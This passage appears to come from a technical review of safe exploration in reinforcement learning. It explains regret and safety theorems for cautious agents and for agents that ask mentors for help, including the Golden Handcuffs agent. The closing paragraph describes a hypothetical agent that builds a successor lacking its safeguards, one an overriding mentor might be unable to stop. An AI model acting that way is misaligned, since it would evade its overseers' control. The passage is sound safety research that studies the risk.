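The existing policy is assumed to work well in familiar situations, represented by the point x = 0, so r(0, 1) is above zero. The reward is also assumed to change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The distance ‖x‖ therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is, and how bad committing could be.

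As with waiting at the bridge, the agent learns nothing by abstaining. It sees the reward for committing only when it commits.

Their first theorem shows why the agent has to consider how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose the distribution of inputs has such a heavy tail that the average distance from the origin is infinite. This is the case, for example, if the chance of a distance greater than R is 1/R for every R above 1. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖. An agent that always commits on its first step has an expected regret of at least

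E[0 − (1 − L‖x‖)] = L E‖x‖ − 1 = ∞

An agent that abstains for the first few steps, or commits only with some fixed probability, still has infinite expected loss. Standard bandit algorithms all have this problem because they begin by trying every action. The theorem depends on the loss having an infinite mean. With lighter tails, a single rash step has a finite expected loss, although it may still be very large.

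The second theorem shows that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin. The reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 − L‖x‖, which equals 1 − LT at that distance. Both possibilities fit what the agent knows about familiar inputs. If they are equally likely:

- An agent that ever commits has an average regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, because it learns nothing before its first commitment and has a 50% chance of making it in the bad world.
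- An agent that never commits has an average regret of T/2, because it misses 1 point per step in the good world.

In both cases, regret grows in proportion to T. With L = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, it is at least 249.5 if the agent commits and 500 if it does not. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added safe option that yields too little reward.

Between these two extremes, a cautious agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

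1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin. Outside this trusted region, it always abstains.
2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the input.
3. In each cube, it commits and keeps an average of the rewards.
4. It stops committing in a cube once that average is so low that the true reward is almost certainly negative throughout the cube.

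For a million steps, the radius is about 13.8. If L is 1, the reward inside the trusted region cannot fall much below −14, so a mistake there is bad but not disastrous. The algorithm is cautious only about where it experiments. It is optimistic inside the region and keeps committing until it has evidence of harm.

Its expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T ν̄(ln T)

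where σ² measures the noise in the rewards and ν̄(ln T) is the probability that an input lies outside the trusted region. Both terms grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs. But the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With one dimension, L + σ² = 1 and no additional constant, the first term stays above T until about 25 million steps. An agent that always abstained would also have a regret of at most T. With ten dimensions, the exponent is 11/12, and the guarantee takes far longer to be of any use.

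The second term measures what the agent loses by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. If the chance of a distance greater than R is 1/R, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs over a million steps, even if the existing policy would have done well on them.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real inputs may drift over time and that rewards may not change smoothly. The algorithm must also know L, just as the Mars rover had to know how quickly the ground could change. Their model is also limited in what it counts as irreparable harm. A loss of a million points ruins a run of a thousand steps but matters little over a trillion. A trap is worse, because the loss from it grows for as long as the run lasts. They suggest studying traps in future work.

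### Asking for help

A mentor who knows which door leads to heaven can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with one answer. In an exploration POMDP, a mentor is another source of observations, and the agent can calculate how much an answer is worth. At the original bridge, perfect information is worth 8 points and the best plan with tests is worth 5.22, so the robot should ask a mentor who knows the bridge's condition if asking takes less than 2.78 points off its score. A mentor who is right only 90% of the time is worth no more than an ordinary test.

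This calculation still depends on the prior. A robot that puts the chance of rot at 1% would give up at most 1 point for the same perfect answer. Learning theorists therefore usually set a rule for when the agent must consult the mentor, and prove that the agent performs well in every environment in some class.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward function, but can let an advisor who knows both choose its action at any time. The advisor helps the agent learn the reward and avoid both traps and "Bayesian paranoia", in which fear of traps keeps it from trying anything. The setting includes general environments, not only MDPs. Assuming that the advisor knows the environment is a strong assumption, since few people know exactly how an unfamiliar environment works. Kosoy's 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning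 proves a regret bound for an agent that asks for help in an environment with traps.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when the expected information gain from a stretch of exploration is higher. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control approaches zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. It can surpass the mentor because it learns from the mentor's actions without having to copy them.

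Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent (2020) uses a form of Thompson sampling to decide when to ask its mentor, and plans pessimistically over several world models. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, its performance also catches up with a single mentor's in the limit, but the proof gives no rate.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) adds the assumption that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states. If a mentor drives safely up a slope of 20 degrees, the agent can infer that a slope of 20.1 degrees is probably safe too. In an environment with infinitely many states, an agent may never see the same state twice, so without this assumption it could not use what it has learned to tell which actions are safe in a new state.

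*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions from online learning, both the agent's regret and its number of questions are sublinear. For example, if the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the share of steps on which it asked for help would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A preprint of the paper suggests that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. A companion paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, *Avoiding catastrophe in online learning by asking for help*, also proves a regret guarantee for an agent that asks a limited number of questions.

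| Method | Main assumption | How often the agent asks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2019) | An advisor can choose actions for the agent | A limited number of times | A regret bound despite traps |
| Cohen and Hutter (2020) | One mentor is available | When a rule based on Thompson sampling requires it | Matches the mentor in the limit, with no rate |
| Mentee | One mentor is available | With a probability that approaches zero | Matches or exceeds the mentor in the limit |
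| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor is available, and similar states call for similar behaviour | A sublinear number of times | Sublinear regret |

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent combines a mentor with the pessimistic prior described earlier, which allows a reward of −L even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The agent calculates V, the expected value of its best plan under its current belief, on a scale where earning r on every step has a value of r. At step t it follows three rules:

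1. If V is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for that step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that is best under its belief.

The first rule is for safety. Let p be the agent's probability that it will receive −L on every step from now on. Since its value is at most 1 in every other case,

V ≤ (1 − p) − Lp = 1 − (L + 1)p

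and V is −1 or less whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, a mentor therefore takes over at the latest when this probability reaches 2%.

The second rule lets the agent learn from the mentors' behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, a random handover at step 1,000 lasts about 12 steps, and the mentors are in control more than half of the time. Their share slowly approaches zero, falling to about 19% by step one million and about 3% by step one billion.

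Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on the agent's regret against its best mentor. For any ε above zero, among the first T steps, the number on which the agent's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The bound applies to every mentor that the random rule selects often enough.

The constants in the proof are large. With one mentor, L = 99, a discount factor of 0.9, and a generous prior weight of 37% on the true environment, the bound on the average squared shortfall takes about 10¹⁵ steps to drop below 1. The shortfall can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until then. An actual agent might learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

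This bound also measures regret from the agent's current position, so it does not show that the agent avoids traps. A separate theorem covers safety.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history, such as a particular harmful sequence of actions. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

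L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own plan never triggers E before a mentor has done so.

The proof relies on a broad prior that gives weight to every computable environment, with more weight for shorter descriptions. For any simple event E, the prior therefore includes a world that matches everything the agent has observed so far but gives a reward of −L forever once E happens. As long as E has never happened, the agent has no evidence against this world. The world's weight is roughly 2^(−K(E)), so if L is large enough, any action that would trigger E has an expected value of −1 or below. The agent then either chooses a different action or hands over control.

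A mentor who triggers E once does not necessarily make E acceptable. If L is 1,000 times as large as the theorem requires, the agent's own plan cannot trigger E until mentors have triggered it 36 times.

If short programs describe all the mentors, the event E can also be "an action that no mentor would ever take". With a large enough L, the agent then never takes such an action. This protects it from dangers that nobody has listed, as long as the mentors avoid them.

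The required L doubles with each bit in the description of E. Ignoring the constant, a 20-bit event needs an L of about a million, and a 100-bit event needs about 10³⁰. A larger L also makes the agent more reluctant to do anything new. Ebtekar and Cohen expect that only experiments can show whether any value of L balances safety and performance acceptably.

### Objections to relying on a mentor

Liaw and Plaut object that a mentor may not be available. As AI systems multiply, it may be impractical to give each one a human supervisor, and an agent may need to act safely before help arrives. They instead let the agent abstain, but this requires a safe way of doing nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen reply in part that the mentor can be another AI policy that the designer trusts, and that the agent needs the mentor less and less often.

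A mentor can also be wrong. The Golden Handcuffs agent's mentor must know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe, which is less than some methods of human oversight require. But in the example above, mentors control more than 200,000 of the agent's first million steps. If they have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal error on each, they will probably make at least one. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their safety guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. They say that how feasible this is still needs research.

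Safe mentors may also hold the agent back. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so the rule that prevents disasters may prevent good outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

The method still depends on realisability, and the regret bound gets worse as the prior weight of the true environment falls. The prior makes this assumption easier to accept because it includes every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer can calculate such a prior exactly, so nobody can build the agent as defined. Narrowing the prior to make the calculation possible increases the risk of leaving out the true environment.

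Ebtekar and Cohen offer two responses. First, Cohen and Hutter's earlier work shows how to adjust the prior to protect against events that a program can recognise quickly, although the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Second, recent research suggests that neural networks may succeed because they approximate this kind of prior, in which case existing training methods might be adaptable. The second response is a hope about future systems, and neither theorem covers a neural network that only approximates the prior.

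The handover might also come too late. The agent's own calculations trigger it, so nobody has to notice a problem and press a button, and the mentor can then shut the agent down. But the agent plans as if it will never hand over control, and it might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that a mentor who then overrides the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.
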